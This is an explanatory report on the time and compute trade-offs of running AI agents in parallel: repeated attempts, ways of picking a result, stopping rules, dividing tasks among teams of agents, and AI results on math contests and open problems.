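|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 10 |
| 20% | 59% | 83% | 97% | 5 |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | 99.998% | 2 |

If an agent succeeds on 20% of its attempts, an operator needs 11 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. Running them one at a time and stopping at the first success would take 4.6 attempts on average. Running all 11 at once is therefore about 4.6 times as fast and uses 2.4 times the compute. On a task that the agent always completes, parallel attempts save almost no time.

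### Attempts that fail together

The second formula holds only if attempts are independent, meaning that one failure does not make another more likely. Attempts can be far from independent: on tasks of about two hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its overall success rate is 50%. If it had a 50% chance on every task, eight independent attempts would give it a 99.6% chance of at least one success. Here, eight attempts raise the overall rate only to about 66.5%, and further attempts could not raise it past two thirds, because the agent always fails on a third of the tasks.

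Retries in series have the same problem. After one failure, the task is twice as likely to come from the third of tasks that always fail as from the mixed third, so the next attempt has a 17% chance of success instead of 50%. The chance falls to 10% after two failures and to under 6% after three. An operator who expects to need two attempts on average could wait forever, and would do better to hand the task to a person after one or two failures.

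This greatly reduces the gain in speed. If an agent is 8.5 times faster than a person, as in the freelancer study, and the person redoes the task when every attempt fails, one attempt with a 50% chance of success gives an expected speedup of 1.6 times. Eight independent attempts would raise that to 8.2 times, but eight with METR's pattern of failures raise it only to 2.2.

More attempts could still solve some of the tasks that the agent "always" fails. METR launches six runs per task, so "always" presumably means six failures. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each run would fail all six about half the time.

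Search tasks show the same effect. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) ran GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model with 30 billion weights, eight times on each of 150 questions from BrowseComp. These are obscure factual questions that require long web searches. A single run was right 27% of the time, and at least one of the eight was right on 59% of the questions. If the runs had been independent, each with a 27% chance on every question, at least one would have been right on 92%. On HLE, a set of expert-level academic questions, a single run was right 25% of the time and at least one of the eight was right on 51% of the questions, compared with 90% for independent runs.

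### Choosing a result

Parallel attempts only help if a person or program can pick out a good one. The most reliable way is to use an automatic checker. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it, so one success among a thousand attempts is enough. Test suites can check programs in the same way, but they are less reliable because tests miss errors.

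In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) had to choose among sampled programs for 167 programming-contest problems. Each problem came with a few public tests, but hidden tests decided whether a solution was correct. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write up to a dozen more tests per problem and chose the program that passed the most. A program could pass all of these tests and still fail the hidden ones.

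A majority vote needs no checker, but it works only when answers are short enough to match exactly, such as numbers, and the right answer is the most common one. On a yes-or-no question that the model gets right 60% of the time, a majority vote over nine samples is right 73% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right just 27%, so more samples make the result worse. When wrong answers are scattered over many values, the right one can win with far less than half the votes.

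A scoring model can also rate each answer, so that the operator keeps the one with the highest score. Agents often skip the separate model and rate their own confidence. Finally, another model can read the attempts and write a new answer from them. Lee and colleagues built AggAgent, an agent that does this with tools for searching the records of all the runs, since the full records are too long to read at once. On BrowseComp, they compared the methods on the same sets of eight runs:

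| Way of choosing | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One run, no choice | 27% | 50% |
| Majority vote | 33% | 61% |
| Run with the fewest tool calls | 41% | 67% |
| Run with the highest stated confidence | 51% | 71% |
| A model reads all the final answers | 53% | 71% |
| AggAgent | 56% | 71% |

With GLM-4.7-Flash, AggAgent came close to the 59% that a perfect checker would reach. The majority vote gained little because wrong runs outnumbered right ones on most questions. The models' stated confidence was a good guide here, but they judged their own long written answers badly.

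Combining several attempts can also work better than choosing one. On a set of hard medical questions that call for long answers, a single run of GLM-4.7-Flash scored 8.7 and the most confident of eight runs scored 9.9. AggAgent scored 28.0 because it could read the runs and combine good points from them. Across all six test sets, AggAgent added 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs, compared with 41% for a method that summarised every run first.

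### When to stop waiting

Running *N* attempts in parallel takes about *T* only if the attempts take equally long. If an operator waits for all of them, the wall-clock time is that of the slowest attempt. If the three *AgentCgroup* runs of one coding task had started together, waiting for all of them would have taken 402 seconds, a third more than the average run, and accepting the first to finish would have taken 222 seconds.

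With a reliable checker, the best rule is to take the first attempt that passes and cancel the rest. Failed runs lasted much longer than successful ones in *Reveree*, so an operator who waited for every run there would mostly be waiting for failures. An operator without a checker has to wait longer, because voting needs several finished answers.

In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write several reasoning paths at once, each started by its own marker so that the paths would differ. The paths cannot read one another, but the model reads all of them before writing one answer. Wen and colleagues compared rules for when to stop the paths on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers. With eight paths, stopping them all when the first finished was both the fastest rule and the most accurate, with 48.1% of answers correct. Waiting for half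 or all of the paths to finish gave 42.5%. Wen and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the equal length of the paths, which kept any one of them from dominating the final answer. The rule works because the model can use unfinished paths, so it would not carry over to a plain vote among the paths' answers.

An operator can also watch the vote while the chains are still running. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel-Probe*, interrupted each of many chains every 500 tokens and forced it to give its current answer. The answer that eventually won the vote first took the lead, on average, when the chains had reached only 31% of the length of the longest one. Their method, also called Parallel-Probe, waits through a warm-up period and then applies two rules:

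1. If the majority answer has stayed the same for a set number of checks in a row, stop every chain and return it.
2. If a chain has disagreed with the majority for a set number of checks in a row, stop that chain.

They compared it with other ways of sampling on three mathematics contests. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, with the time that the longest sequence of tokens would take at 50 tokens a second:

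| Method | Correct | Sequential tokens | Total tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 chains at once, vote when all finish | 68.6% | 31,900 | 1.10 million | 11 minutes |
| One chain at a time, stop when the vote is clear | 68.6% | 399,100 | 0.40 million | 2.2 hours |
| Batches of eight, stop when the vote is stable | 68.6% | 133,900 | 0.77 million | 45 minutes |
| 64 at once, each stops when its own answer settles | 63.2% | 27,400 | 0.89 million | 9 minutes |
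| Parallel-Probe | 68.5% | 21,600 | 0.82 million | 7 minutes |

Sampling one chain at a time matched the full vote's accuracy with 64% fewer tokens but took more than twelve times as long. Parallel-Probe reduced both time and compute. Across the four model sizes that Zheng and colleagues tested, it cut sequential tokens by 31 to 36% and total tokens by 22 to 26%. Accuracy stayed about the same except with the 1.7-billion-weight model, where it fell from 47.0 to 45.1%. These results come from replaying recorded chains, so the times are estimates.

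The full vote wastes time because chain lengths vary so much. The 64 chains averaged about 17,000 tokens, but the longest was nearly 32,000, so waiting for all of them took almost twice as long as running one average chain.

### What extra chains cost

For a single user on idle hardware, extra chains add little running time because the chip fetches the model's weights once for all of them, as it does for a batch of users. Wen and colleagues measured this with a model of 1.5 billion weights on one graphics chip. Eight chains added 7.1% to the running time, and 16 chains took less than twice as long as one chain of the same length. Part of this result comes from their stopping rule, since with more chains, one is more likely to finish early.

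A commercial provider fills each batch with other users' requests, so it has no idle hardware. Eight chains take up eight places that other customers could have paid for, and the operator pays about eight times as much. The near-flat running time therefore shows that parallel sampling need not slow a user down, but it is a poor guide to its price.

Much of the extra compute does not improve accuracy. In *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested four models on seven sets of questions with three ways of choosing an answer, giving 84 combinations. For each combination, they gave every question the same number of samples, up to 128, and found the smallest number that produced the best overall accuracy. They then compared it with the number each question needed to reach its own best accuracy. The average question needed fewer samples than the shared number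 in 79 of the 84 combinations, and less than half as many in 78.

The reason resembles METR's thirds. Wang and colleagues found that the model always answers some questions correctly and others incorrectly, so one sample is as good as a hundred. On other questions, the most common answer is wrong, so voting over more samples makes the result worse. A smaller group keeps improving with more samples, which raises the number of samples used for every question.

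Unneeded chains also add time, since the slowest of 100 chains usually takes longer than the slowest of ten. Wang and colleagues trained a small predictor that uses the model's internal state after it has read a question to estimate how many chains the question needs. The predictor sets the number before any chain starts, so the chains still run in parallel. This cut both running time and memory use by more than half compared with ordinary parallel sampling, and accuracy changed by less than 2%.

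### When one long chain is worth more than many short ones

Parallel sampling would save the most time if several short chains could replace a long one. At 50 tokens a second, eight chains of 16,000 tokens running together take about five minutes, while one chain of 128,000 tokens takes about 43. But on some problems, no practical number of short chains can replace a long one.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues proved this in *Let Me Think!* (2025) for a problem about graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. The input is three of the points, *s*, *t*₁ and *t*₂, and a list of the links in random order. Exactly one of *t*₁ and *t*₂ can be reached from *s* by following links, and the task is to determine which. A random guess is right half the time. The natural method is to start at *s* and follow the links, with each step depending on where the last link led.

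The simplest case has two separate paths of *L* links each. A solver that can look up the neighbours of one point at a time can always find the answer with *L* − 1 lookups. With (*L* − 2)/2 lookups or fewer, it is right exactly half the time, whatever its method. A majority vote among a thousand solvers with that few lookups is also right half the time.

The paper's first theorem applies directly to language models with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. On a graph with *n* points, a single chain can solve every case if its length grows as a fixed power of *n*. A majority vote over many chains of constant length does no better than chance on large graphs, even if the number of chains also grows as a fixed power of *n*. The proof assumes that circuits of fixed depth (the class TC⁰) cannot solve every problem that a computer with very little memory can solve (the class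 L). The theorem covers only chains of constant length and does not establish an exponential gap.

The "exponentially many" of the paper's subtitle comes from a different theorem, about an idealised solver that can look up only *s* and points that earlier lookups have revealed. Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that the length of a chain is proportional to the number of lookups. Their graph has a series of *d* junctions. Between each junction and the next run two paths, one of *l* links and one of 2*l*, and the solver cannot tell which is shorter. For any δ between 0 and 1:

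- A solver with (1 + δ) × 2*ld* lookups can succeed with probability at least 1 − exp(−δ²*d*/2).
- A solver with (1 − δ) × 1.5*ld* lookups or fewer succeeds with probability at most ½ + exp(−0.75δ²*d*).

With δ = ¼, the long chain has about 2.2 times as many lookups as the short one. With 100 junctions, the long chain is right at least 95.6% of the time, while a short chain beats guessing by at most 0.9 percentage points. A majority vote would need at least about 550 short chains to be right two thirds of the time, and with 200 junctions it would need at least 6 million. The number of short chains needed to make up for cutting the length by a little more than half thus grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

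Language models may not work the way the idealised solver does, and a model with access to a computer could write a short program to search the graph. Mirtaheri and colleagues also ran experiments on such graphs, using small models they trained themselves and a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. In both cases, over some range of chain lengths, offsetting a small cut in length required a large increase in the number of chains.

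### Why the experiments seem to conflict

Experiments on other tasks give mixed results. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to many words. The model then received words in turn and had to keep a running total of their numbers. The task requires many steps without a mistake, but no planning. DeepSeek-V3, answering without a reasoning chain, could not handle more than six words at a time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 2,176.

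Sinha and colleagues then tested whether voting could replace the chain. At each turn, Gemma3 12B answered directly many times, using about as many tokens in total as one chain would have used. Voting did only slightly better than a single direct answer and far worse than the chain. None of the short answers contained the intermediate steps, so voting could not recover them.

Small errors also add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability *q* and never corrects itself, it completes *n* steps with probability *q*^*n*. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time, and five attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. It completes 500 steps only 0.7% of the time, so the same 90% chance takes about 350 attempts, and for 1,000 steps it takes more than 50,000. A longer chain that checks its own work uses much less compute.

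Gu and colleagues reached an apparently opposite result. They compared two ways of getting several full solutions from a reasoning model. In the first, the model solved the problem several times independently, and they took a majority vote or used tests to choose the best solution. In the second, the model solved the problem once, and then, over up to eight rounds, they showed it its earlier answers and asked it to answer again or to find and fix its mistakes. Independent attempts did better on both contest mathematics and programming problems. They could also all run at the same time, while each revision had to wait for the one before.

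Gu and colleagues tested three explanations:

- The vote might account for the difference. They applied the same vote, and the same choice by tests, to the solutions from the revision rounds. This narrowed the gap in some cases but did not close it.
- The growing input might confuse the model. They put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code in front of programming problems, and accuracy barely changed (62.2% without the code and 63.2% with it).
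- The model might stop exploring. Successive revisions resembled one another more than independent solutions did, and the model reasoned less each time. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could see all its earlier solutions, its reasoning shrank to under 2,000 tokens on average.

The third explanation fits best. In one case, Qwen3-14B answered 147 in both the seventh and eighth rounds, with nearly the same reasoning, when the correct answer was 735. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same failing program three times, although it received the program's error each time.

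Wen and colleagues found that a model can also struggle to recover from a bad start within a single chain. They took wrong solutions, kept the first 100 to 1,600 tokens and had the model continue from there. The more of the wrong solution they kept, the less often the model reached the right answer. Independent attempts start from scratch, so they don't inherit these early mistakes.

The remaining conflict is over whether one long chain does better than a vote over several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. For *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to keep its reasoning to a requested length. At equal totals, the vote almost always did worse than the one longer chain, although it still improved on a single chain as long as each one in the vote, in some cases by more than 10%. Wen and colleagues found that the vote did better, and both groups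 started from versions of the same small model.

The difference lies in the length of the chains. Aggarwal and Welleck's model wrote at most about 3,600 tokens, too few for a hard problem, so a longer chain still helped a great deal. Wen and colleagues went up to 128,000 tokens. Their results on AIME 2024 show where the advantage changes sides:

| Total tokens | One chain | Four paths | Eight paths |
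|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 23.5% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| 16,000 | 26.1% | 30.2% | 22.3% |
| 32,000 | 28.3% | 38.1% | 35.0% |
| 64,000 | 27.1% | 43.3% | 41.5% |
| 128,000 | 27.4% | 36.7% | 48.1% |

With a total of 8,000 tokens, eight parallel paths get only 1,000 each, too few to finish the work. A single chain stops improving at around 32,000 tokens, and beyond that, extra tokens help more in new paths. At the largest budget of 128,000 tokens, each of the eight paths is 16,000 tokens long, so they finish in about an eighth of the time a single chain using the full budget would take.

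Parallel sampling therefore saves time when each chain is long enough to solve the problem and the main risk is a wrong start, as in contest mathematics. When a task has many dependent steps, each chain must be long enough to cover all of them, and running more chains cannot shorten that work. The chain length at which adding chains helps more than extending one has to be measured for each model. Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2025, and a stronger model may keep improving with a single chain up to a greater length.

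### Parallel reasoning in agents and commercial services

An agent can also use parallel chains to prepare its next step. *Second Thought* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had a model keep thinking while it wrote a tool call and waited for the result. As soon as the model finished reasoning, four extra streams started from the same point. One checked the assumptions behind the plan, one recalled earlier instructions, one worked out how to respond to each likely result, and one looked for a different approach. Each stream wrote separate notes of at most 25 words, so the harness could stop the streams when the tool result arrived and keep every finished note. The agent therefore never waited for the slowest stream.

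Sun and colleagues tested three models on three sets of tasks in programming, command-line work and customer service. The agents needed fewer turns in all nine combinations. Their success rate rose by 12.4 and 10.2 percentage points in two combinations and did not change significantly in the others. In a timed replay, the median task finished 10.9% sooner. When the researchers made the agent do the extra reasoning in its main chain instead, it wrote 1.3 to 3.2 times as many tokens in sequence and succeeded less often.

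Commercial services also run attempts in parallel. Lee and colleagues cite systems from Anthropic, the code editor company Cursor, and the developers of Kimi as settings where several runs on one task are natural. Zheng and colleagues cite Google's Gemini 2.5 as a model that explores several chains of reasoning and combines them.

A "pro" or deep-thinking mode that takes longer and costs more may be running longer chains, more chains or both, and users cannot tell which from the waiting time alone. A customer billed for every token can roughly estimate the number of chains from the token count. If each chain runs at 50 tokens a second, it writes 30,000 tokens in ten minutes, so a ten-minute response that used 400,000 output tokens must have come from at least 14 chains.

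Speed comparisons with human experts should account for the number of chains. If 64 chains run for up to ten minutes each, the customer waits up to ten minutes, but the service may use more than ten agent-hours. Comparing that wait with one expert's time means comparing 64 workers with one. Several experts working separately on the same problem would also produce a first solution sooner than one expert, though few employers would pay for that.

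## Dividing one task among many agents

In parallel sampling, every agent attempts the whole task. An operator can instead give each agent a different part of the task, which *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) calls structural parallelism. Dividing the task can save time even when one agent would always complete it, a case where parallel sampling saves almost none. The time saved depends on how the task divides, because some parts need the results of others.

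### The critical path

Suppose that the task is to build a small web shop, and that one agent would need these times for its parts:

**plan (10 minutes) → server (40), web pages (25), manual (15) → combine and test (20)**

The server, the web pages and the manual all depend on the plan but not on one another, and the final step depends on all three. One agent takes 110 minutes. Three agents can do the middle parts at the same time, but the final step cannot start until the server, the slowest part, is ready. The team takes 10 + 40 + 20 = 70 minutes, so it is about 1.6 times as fast as one agent.

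The plan, the server and the final step form the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the wall-clock time of a team of agents as the total running time along the slowest path from start to finish. Steps off that path add to the cost but not to the time. If an agent wrote the manual in one minute instead of 15, the team would still need 70 minutes.

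Splitting the server between two agents, at 20 minutes each, would shorten the critical path. The web pages would then be the slowest branch, and the team would finish in 55 minutes. Planning and the final step would still take 30 minutes with any number of agents, so the speedup cannot exceed 3.7. This limit is an example of Amdahl's law, where the middle parts are the share of the work that speeds up.

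In practice, the whole diagram is often unknown at the start, because an agent discovers what needs doing only as it works. *A Two-Tier Perspective* models a diagram that grows during the run, with a scheduler that starts each subtask once its inputs exist.

### When one agent is faster than several

The web shop example assumes that dividing the work costs nothing. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, describe two costs that a single agent avoids. Re-exploration is the time that agents spend rediscovering facts and decisions that the planning agent already has. Alignment is the time it takes to reconcile parts that don't fit together, such as chapters that use different symbols for the same thing. For a group of subtasks that do not depend on one another, division saves time only if

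**longest subtask + re-exploration + alignment < all the subtasks added together**

Only the longest subtask counts on the left because the agents with shorter ones finish early and wait. If all *n* subtasks are equally long, the two overheads together must take less time than *n* − 1 subtasks.

Lin and colleagues built a system, also called SquidAgent, that applies this rule before the work starts. A planning agent breaks the request into subtasks and estimates the output tokens that each will need. The system uses tokens because models predict them better than running times. Across 59 subtasks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values (1 would mean a perfectly predicted order) was 0.77 for tokens and 0.16 for time. To allow for errors, SquidAgent divides a group only if the estimated speedup is above 1.9:

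| Work | Subtasks | Estimated alignment cost | Estimated speedup | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters of a mathematics textbook | 6 | 2,500 tokens | 5.09 | divide |
| Appendices to the textbook | 4 | 6,000 tokens | 1.45 | one agent |
| Scripts that analyse climate data | 4 | 2,000 tokens | 3.53 | divide |
| Reports on the scripts' results | 3 | 5,000 tokens | 0.93 | one agent |

If the three climate reports are equally long, a speedup of 0.93 means each needs about 2,250 tokens. One agent would write 6,750 tokens in a row, while a team working in parallel would need the time for 2,250 tokens of writing and 5,000 of alignment, or 7,250 in total. The reports are short but must quote exact numbers from every script. The textbook chapters are about six times as long and need less alignment, so dividing them saves a lot of time.

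The estimate of 1.45 for the appendices was too optimistic. In tests with the same plan, the system produced 34 to 41 words a second when several agents wrote the appendices and 45 to 51 when one agent did. The appendices have to cite exact theorem numbers and symbols from all six chapters.

SquidAgent also reduces the overhead of dividing a task. Each worker starts with a copy of the planning agent's conversation, so it already has the plan, and the planning agent sets shared conventions before the workers begin. On four tasks, the full system averaged 43 words a second. It averaged 31 without the copied conversation, 33 without the shared conventions, and 29 when it divided every group regardless of the estimate.

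Across nine software and writing tasks, the parallel system SquidAgent took 483 seconds on average and Claude Code alone took 1,232, so SquidAgent was about 2.6 times as fast. An AI judge gave both nearly the same quality score (98% and 97%). Other parallel systems did worse. On the textbook-writing task, Flow took 1,153 seconds, while Claude Code alone took 757. AgentConductor averaged 229 seconds per task, faster than SquidAgent, but wrote about a quarter as many words and scored 82%.

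The rule suits work that is mostly writing. It leaves out tool time, so it could be wrong for coding agents that spend a third of their time running tests.

### Agents that share what they find

Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, tested a way to avoid these drawbacks without a planning agent. Their system, DeLM, gives the agents a shared log and a shared list of subtasks, where each agent can see what the others have claimed. Agents post findings, failed approaches and unfinished but usable files to the log as soon as they have them. Each agent works on its own copy of the files, takes what it needs from the others and submits a complete solution.

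Mao and colleagues compared DeLM with single agents on ten tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents work through a command line. They chose tasks that GPT-6 Astra had needed 15 minutes to an hour to finish alone, since on short tasks a single agent often finishes before coordination can pay off. The table shows averages per task:

| | GPT-6 Astra: time | Speedup | Cost | Claude Opus 5.5: time | Speedup | Cost |
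|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 26.9 min | 1 | $9.01 | 130.8 min | 1 | $20.31 |
| One agent that delegates to built-in subagents | 20.0 min | 1.34 | $25.80 | 138.6 min | 0.94 | $30.88 |
| Two DeLM agents | 17.5 min | 1.54 | $13.65 | 64.8 min | 2.02 | $17.91 |
| Four DeLM agents | 13.2 min | 2.05 | $23.90 | 52.5 min | 2.49 | $29.98 |

With DeLM, a person would have to complete the average task in under 13 minutes to finish before Astra, down from 27 minutes with a single agent, and in under 53 minutes to finish before Opus, down from 131. The DeLM agents also succeeded more often. The success rate rose from 72% with one Astra agent to 85% with two, then slipped to 82% with four, probably because each solution contained more parts that other agents had written. The Astra speedups may be somewhat too high, because Mao and colleagues picked tasks on which Astra alone had been slow,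 and some of those runs may have been slow by chance.

Amdahl's law, assuming a share *f* of the work divides evenly among the agents, fits the Astra figures well. A speedup of 1.54 with two agents gives *f* = 0.70, and 2.05 with four gives *f* = 0.68. If about 70% of the work is divisible, ten agents would be about 2.7 times as fast as one, and no number of agents could be much more than 3 times as fast. These estimates are probably too high, since the law leaves out coordination costs that grow with the team.

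The Opus figures do not fit the law. Two agents were 2.02 times as fast as one, which would require *f*, the divisible share of the work, to be slightly more than 1, while the figure for four agents gives 0.80. Random variation could explain a result just above 2, but if nearly all the work were divisible, four agents should have been almost four times as fast. Two agents cost $17.91 per task and one cost $20.31, so the team apparently did less work than the single agent, which the law does not allow for. Mao and colleagues explain that once one agent has hit a dead end, the others can skip it, whereas a single agent has to run into every dead end itself.

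The divisible share also depends on the kind of task. On ten tasks from DeepSWE, which involve long changes to large codebases, Astra's speedup was 1.25 with two agents and 1.34 with four. The same calculation gives a divisible share of 34 to 40% and a maximum speedup of 1.5 to 1.7.

One Terminal-Bench task was to build a retro games console. A single Astra agent built the processor, graphics and audio one after another in 27.0 minutes. With two agents, one built the graphics and system components while the other built the processor and then the audio, and they finished in 20.9 minutes. With four agents, each built one component, and they finished in 7.5 minutes. Going from two agents to four made the build 2.8 times as fast, which is more than dividing the work alone can explain, so chance or less wasted work must account for part of the gain.

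On the same task, an Opus agent using Claude Code's built-in subagents spent 73% of its time waiting for them, while four DeLM agents spent 2% of their time waiting and finished 5.5 times sooner. Posting unfinished work helps here by shortening the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. In a task about matching telecom records, one agent shared its matching program as soon as the program ran, and another built the next stage on it while the first agent was still tuning it.

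Mao and colleagues also compared how long different numbers of agents took to reach the same quality. They gave Opus two hours to rebuild ctags, a tool that indexes source code, and tracked the share of hidden tests its version passed. One agent reached 34% after two hours. Two agents reached that level after about 95 minutes and four after about 60, so they were 1.3 and 2 times as fast.

### Agreeing on who does what

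DeLM's speedups depend on its coordination features. When Mao and colleagues removed any one of them, two agents were only 0.82 to 1.09 times as fast as one. Hiding which agent was working on what reduced the speedup most, because agents then claimed overlapping work and noticed only after both had spent time on it.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with older models and smaller jobs. The researchers gave sets of twenty programming subtasks to teams of up to five agents. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the median speedup over a single agent was 1.36. When the agents chose subtasks themselves, it was 0.88, meaning the team was slower. These agents overwrote one another's files and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were finished. Their work failed a median of 19 tests, compared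 with 4 for teams with assigned subtasks.

DeLM agents also choose their own subtasks, so choice alone is not the problem. They can see one another's claims, and they do not edit the same copy of a file. Without visible claims, their speedup fell to 0.82 with Opus and 0.87 with Astra, close to the 0.88 that Mieczkowski and colleagues measured. Letting agents choose also allows a fast agent to take over work from a slow one. The average agent waited a median of 1.4 seconds per round for the slowest one when agents chose their subtasks, and 2.6 seconds when the researchers assigned them.

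Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded the messages and file use of coding teams in 1,902 runs. In one set of ten runs, eight agents each wrote one step of an eight-step invoice calculation. All ten failed because the agents never agreed whether to round after each step or only at the end. They discussed it every time, but the decision involved two agents' parts, and neither was responsible for it. Calling one agent the coordinator in its instructions did not reliably improve success in the study's main experiments.

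### Two measures of parallel work

Timing one agent and a team on the same task, as Mao and colleagues did, measures the speedup directly. Many studies instead calculate a ratio from the team's run alone. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, a test of how well models direct other agents, use parallelism gain:

**parallelism gain = (model time + tool time, added over all agents) ÷ wall-clock time**

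A gain of 3 means that the same model and tool calls would have taken three times as long if run one after another. Gao and colleagues found that running more agents at once did not by itself save more time. Of the ten models they tested, Kimi K2.5 ran the most agents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash, which ran a moderate number, had the highest gain.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) count steps instead of time in *From Delegation to Coordination*. Their idealised speedup is the total number of tool-call steps by all agents divided by the number of steps on the critical path. If a main agent takes 20 steps and starts three subagents that take 30, 10 and 10 steps at the same time, the total is 70 steps and the critical path is 20 + 30 = 50, so the idealised speedup is 1.4.

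This ratio treats all steps as equally long, so it does not measure elapsed time. If one of the 10-step subagents runs slow tests while the 30-step one makes quick searches, the team may end up waiting for the 10-step subagent. The ratio also leaves out messages between agents and competition for the same hardware.

Wasted work raises both measures. If the main agent in the example started a fourth subagent that repeated the 30-step search, the total would rise to 100 steps and the idealised speedup to 2.0, but the team would finish no sooner. Something similar happened in Wu, Liu and colleagues' experiments on BrowseComp, the set of hard web-search questions. When they trained only the main agent, the idealised speedup rose from 1.35 to 1.42 even though the critical path, the longest chain of work, grew from 403 to 422 steps. Idealised speedups for the models in their main comparison ranged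 from 1.39 to 1.71, which is modest for a task that seems easy to divide.

### Adding agents and adding people

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, the software engineer Frederick Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. One reason is that *n* people can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of 4 has 6 possible lines of communication and a team of 16 has 120. Destefanis and Aste found that the number of messages between agents also grew almost as fast as the square of team size at first. Much of this growth came from a single round of introductions, and it levelled off in the largest teams, where agents sent more messages to everyone at once.

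Agents with nothing to do still take up the others' time. When Destefanis and Aste gave eight agents a specification with only four parts, the four agents without a part sent 62% of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Total tokens rose with team size, although tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents. Their scaling experiment didn't measure time, so it doesn't show which team size is fastest.

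Extra workers can also fail to improve the result when the deadline is fixed. *SoL-Pi* (2026), a paper about a more efficient harness, compared agents that had two hours to make a program run in fewer simulated machine cycles. A single agent got it down to 1,333 cycles for $39. A coordinator with 20 workers reached only 1,366 cycles for $82. With the more efficient harness, a team of the same size reached 1,127 cycles for $60. Each setup ran only once, so the small gap between the first two results could be chance. The workers also used a different model from the single agent.

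Brooks's comparison is weaker on the time needed to bring in new workers. A new human colleague needs weeks to learn a project, and the people who teach them lose time too. A new agent can start with a copy of another agent's whole conversation, as SquidAgent's workers do, which saves most of that time. Reconciling the agents' separate parts still takes time.

Human involvement can also limit how much time extra agents save. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to work that agents share with a person, treating the decisions that need human judgement as a fixed share that more agents cannot shorten.

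## Contest problems and open research problems

AI systems now work on contest problems that take strong students hours and on research problems that have been open for decades. Speed is easier to compare in contests because AI and people have the same time limit. Open problems have no human baseline because no person has solved them.

### Contests with a shared clock

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems in two sessions of 4.5 hours. In 2024, two systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six, enough for a silver medal. People first translated the problems into a formal language. The systems then solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, 16 times as long as the session in which students attempted them.

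A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit, working from the ordinary text of the problems. Each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. In 2026, Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0, from the social media company Xiaohongshu, became the first AI systems to get full marks, according to *Chinese artificial intelligence conquers the mathematics Olympics* (O'Sullivan, 2026). Five students got full marks in 2025.

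Scores from contests with the same time limit for models and humans do not show how much faster one is than the other. A model that answers in five minutes gets the same marks as one that uses the whole session. The limit is also generous for a language model. With three problems in 4.5 hours, a single chain of thought at 50 tokens a second could run to 270,000 tokens per problem, about twice the longest response OpenAI allows from GPT-6 Astra. A company can also run many copies of a model at once, so the contest may compare a team with one student.

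The time limit did matter in the Putnam, a six-hour, 12-problem competition for university students. In 2025, AxiomProver, built by the company Axiom Math, solved eight problems by the deadline and the other four over the following days, according to wal.sh's *AxiomProver*. Anyone who solved one of those four during the exam was faster than AxiomProver on that problem. The five earlier perfect scores in 98 years all came from people who finished on time, though the page repeats a description of AxiomProver's result as the sixth.

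### A fifty-year-old conjecture in under an hour

The cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, is that any graph without a bridge (a link whose removal would split part of the graph in two) has a collection of closed loops that together run along every link exactly twice. Mathematicians had proved this for several special kinds of graph. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the general case in just under an hour with 64 subagents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. The run used at most about 64 agent-hours.

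OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* is three pages long. It needs to consider only graphs in which three links meet at every point, and it relies on theorems from the 1950s and 1970s to label the links:

1. Each link gets a non-zero label from a set of eight elements, so that the three labels at every point add up to zero.
2. Each label becomes a pair of elements from the same set, so that at every point, each element appears on either two of the links or none.
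3. The links that carry a given element then form closed loops, and every link lies on two such loops because it carries two elements.

The second step is the new part, and the proof that it always works needs only linear algebra.

OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* told the model to assume that a proof existed, to keep most agents unaware of the favoured approach in the early rounds, and to have other agents attack every candidate proof. It also told the model to work for at least eight hours before giving up, so OpenAI evidently expected the run to last longer than the hour it took.

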